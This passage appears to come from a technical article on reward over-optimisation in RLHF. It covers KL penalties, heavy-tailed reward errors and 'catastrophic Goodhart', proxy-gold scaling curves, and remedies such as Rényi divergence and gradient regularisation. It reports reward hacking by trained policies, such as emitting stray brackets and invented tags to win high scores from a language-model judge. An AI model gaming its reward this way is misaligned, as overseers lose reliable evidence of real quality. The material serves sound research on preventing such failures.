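Errors don't always make the true value fall. Suppose that, under the reference model, true value and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances s² and e². (Here e is the standard deviation of the error.) The tilt is the product of exp(v/β) and exp(δ/β), so it acts on the two separately. Each keeps its variance, and its mean rises by its variance divided by β:

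- True value rises by s²/β.
- Error rises by e²/β.
- The KL divergence from the reference model is (s² + e²)/(2β²).

With s = e = 1 and β = 0.5, the measured reward rises by 4 points and the true value by 2, with a KL divergence of 4 nats. An accurate reward would give the same 2-point gain in true value at the same β with a divergence of only 2 nats. At a fixed β, independent errors therefore increase the divergence without reducing the true value. At a fixed divergence, they multiply the gain in true value by s/√(s² + e²), which is 0.71 here.

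In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive a similar rule for selecting outputs by a noisy score, and point out that errors of this kind cannot explain why the true value would fall as the measured reward rises. A correlation between error and value doesn't by itself explain a rise followed by a fall either. If value and error are jointly normal with covariance c, the true value changes by (s² + c)/β, which has the same sign at every β. The true value can rise and then fall only if the relationship between error and value changes as the policy moves, as it does when D becomes common.

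### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−cx) for every positive c. If the measured reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, Z is infinite at every β and no best policy exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high measured reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

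The construction raises the total probability of all outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Those outputs score more than t, so they add at least c to the mean reward. As t grows, less of the policy's behaviour changes, and the KL divergence goes to zero. Suppose, for example, that the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and that c is 10.

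| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | Rise in mean measured reward | KL from reference (nats) | Largest possible rise in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The last column is in standard deviations and assumes the true value is normally distributed. Under that assumption, no policy can raise it by more than √(2 KL) standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also uses this bound. If the new probability shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/t, the measured reward grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero and the true value stays flat. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

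The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the last row of the table, the reference model produces the outputs in question once in 10^18 samples, so a policy that learns from its own samples would never come across them.

The reward must also have a heavy tail. Strictly speaking, this is impossible if the model's answer length is limited, because it then has finitely many possible outputs. A correct-or-incorrect reward is bounded at any answer length. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward can still behave as if its tail were heavy over the range that matters. They tested this on Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that its scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but the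 best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average score by only 0.026 points. The search found no evidence of a heavy tail, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

If both tails are light enough and the error is independent of the true value, weakening the penalty raises the true value as far as it can go. The assumption of independence matters a great deal. In a variation on an example by Kwa and colleagues, the true value has a standard normal distribution. The measurement is exact for outputs with a value above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre ones in between it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true value. Yet an extremely high score almost always comes from a mediocre output with a lucky error, so the true value approaches 1 instead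 of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among mediocre outputs those with values near 1 need the least luck.)

One remedy is to cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself cause errors if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) under the policy. For the three policies in the table, this is 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, so it grows while the KL divergence goes to zero. They prove that limiting this kind of divergence keeps the measured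 reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. Huang and colleagues chose their α = 2 penalty to protect against a faulty reward, and it depends on the same average of π(y)/π_ref(y).

### Measured curves

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true value of many outputs, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

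The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves closely followed

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, and d(a − b d) for best-of-N

where a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies gave higher peaks, as did more training data. Gao and colleagues fitted the second formula to results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted new results up to N = 60,000. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the first formula also fits DPO and similar methods, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

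Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a reference model and weighted them by the exponential of the proxy reward. Their curves therefore describe the Boltzmann target itself, up to sampling error, without the complications of training.

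The peak gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.1% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 98.8% for log M and 56.4% for a straight line in M, so slow growth is better established than the square root. The fit was slightly looser with added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

They derive this form from a model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. No method can then gain more than

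σ √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise this limit. If p is 1, that point is at 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. Real reward models also learn from similarities between answers, which this model leaves out, so the exact numbers don't carry over.

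The formula predicts that the curve levels off rather than falls. In the theory, the proxy is the average true reward given all the comparisons, so it makes no systematic error on the answers it scores highly. A real proxy can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, which can make the curve turn down.

### What the penalty itself contributes

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the curve of gold reward against divergence but did not raise the curve. This agrees with the idealised training path, on which stopping early and strengthening the penalty give the same policy. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected if it brought the policy closer to a Boltzmann distribution. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

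*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model trained against another language model as judge. Policies trained with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all exploited the judge's weaknesses in much the same way. These penalties may have been too weak, since even at 0.1, overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

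Other experiments show a clear benefit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared training with no regularisation, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. They argue that the measured reward is more accurate for these policies, because a sharp peak in it is often an error. The table gives win rates against reference answers for the chat task and accuracy for GSM8K, all in per cent.

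| Task, reward and model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |

Training against the language-model judge without a KL penalty made the model collapse, and adding the penalty prevented this. In the smaller model's runs with such a judge, the policy learned to produce stray brackets and invented formatting tags that earned high scores. With the more reliable rule-based check, the same kind of penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points.

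Ackermann and colleagues also tested regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy. In theory, i rounds have the same optimum as a single run with penalty strength β/i. On a summarisation task, however, a 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1% of comparisons when the reference was regularly replaced and 62.2% when it was fixed, and no fixed β closed the gap. Two procedures with the same Boltzmann target can therefore differ greatly in how far they exploit a faulty reward.

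Verifiable rewards have errors too, because a check may accept wrong answers. On each prompt, the Boltzmann target raises the probability of every accepted answer, right or wrong, by the same factor, so the wrong ones keep their share of the accepted answers' total probability. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured departures from this rule in a tiny transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers. The check accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem.

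Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training without a KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5% when the check accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, but averaged 16.0% when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems. In the second case, the share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. At a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

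This happens because all the problems share the same parameters. Training on a problem where the check rejects a wrong answer makes the model less likely to make that error on every problem, and training on one where the check accepts it makes the error more likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

A KL penalty pulls the share of wrong answers back towards the reference model's level. This helps if training would have amplified the error but hurts if training would have removed it. When each problem had a different wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

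### Does the Bayesian interpretation make the penalty safe?

Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty by treating the reward as evidence that updates a prior, the reference model. The prior then limits the effect of errors in the reward. This is attractive if people will never be able to judge some answers reliably, because what the reference model learned from human text provides a second source of information. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues instead that it is more direct to correct the reward, because a policy kept near the reference model still maximises the wrong one.

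Exact Bayesian conditioning on a faulty measurement can also give bad results. Suppose the reference model answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Conditioning on acceptance then gives a wrong answer 91% of the time, even though the posterior is exactly the distribution of the reference model's accepted answers.

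Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this, which shows that the failure is not specific to the KL penalty. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then the expected true value returns to the reference model's average as we condition on ever higher measured reward.

A small β amplifies errors in the reward. At β = 0.1, the target distribution gives one judge's verdict the weight of ten matching verdicts from independent judges, who would rarely all make the same mistake.

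The Bayesian interpretation protects against over-optimisation if uncertainty about the reward is already factored into it, as in Aouad and colleagues' theory. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the target and the training, which correctly identifies a faulty reward as a problem with the target but doesn't fix it.

The prior's protection also depends on where the reward's errors are. It helps most when the reward overrates outputs that the reference model almost never produces, but it does nothing against typicality bias, where the reward overrates what the reference model already prefers. Even for rare outputs, a limit on the KL divergence is weaker than it may sound. A policy 10 nats from the reference model can put half its probability on outputs that the reference model produces once in a billion samples.

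*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions whether the reference model is a good prior. The model only imitates people, so a policy can be close to the model but far from the people it imitates. If people never take some action and the model gives it a small probability, a policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

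Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns some probability to every computable explanation of its data, and more to simpler ones. In a situation unlike any in its data, it still assigns some probability to people starting to behave in a simple new way, such as maximising a simple reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy with nearly the maximum reward can then have a small total divergence from the imitator, however cautious the people were. The divergence needed depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the new situation. With more training data, the simplest situation that is still new takes a longer program to describe, but this length grows extremely slowly. A limit on the divergence therefore has to stay almost as tight as before to rule out such a policy.

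Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But Cohen and colleagues found that the base model Mixtral-8x7B assigned simple behaviours enough probability that a fine-tuned policy could exploit them, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain as the reference model. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method requires too much computation to use, and they had no practical version to test.
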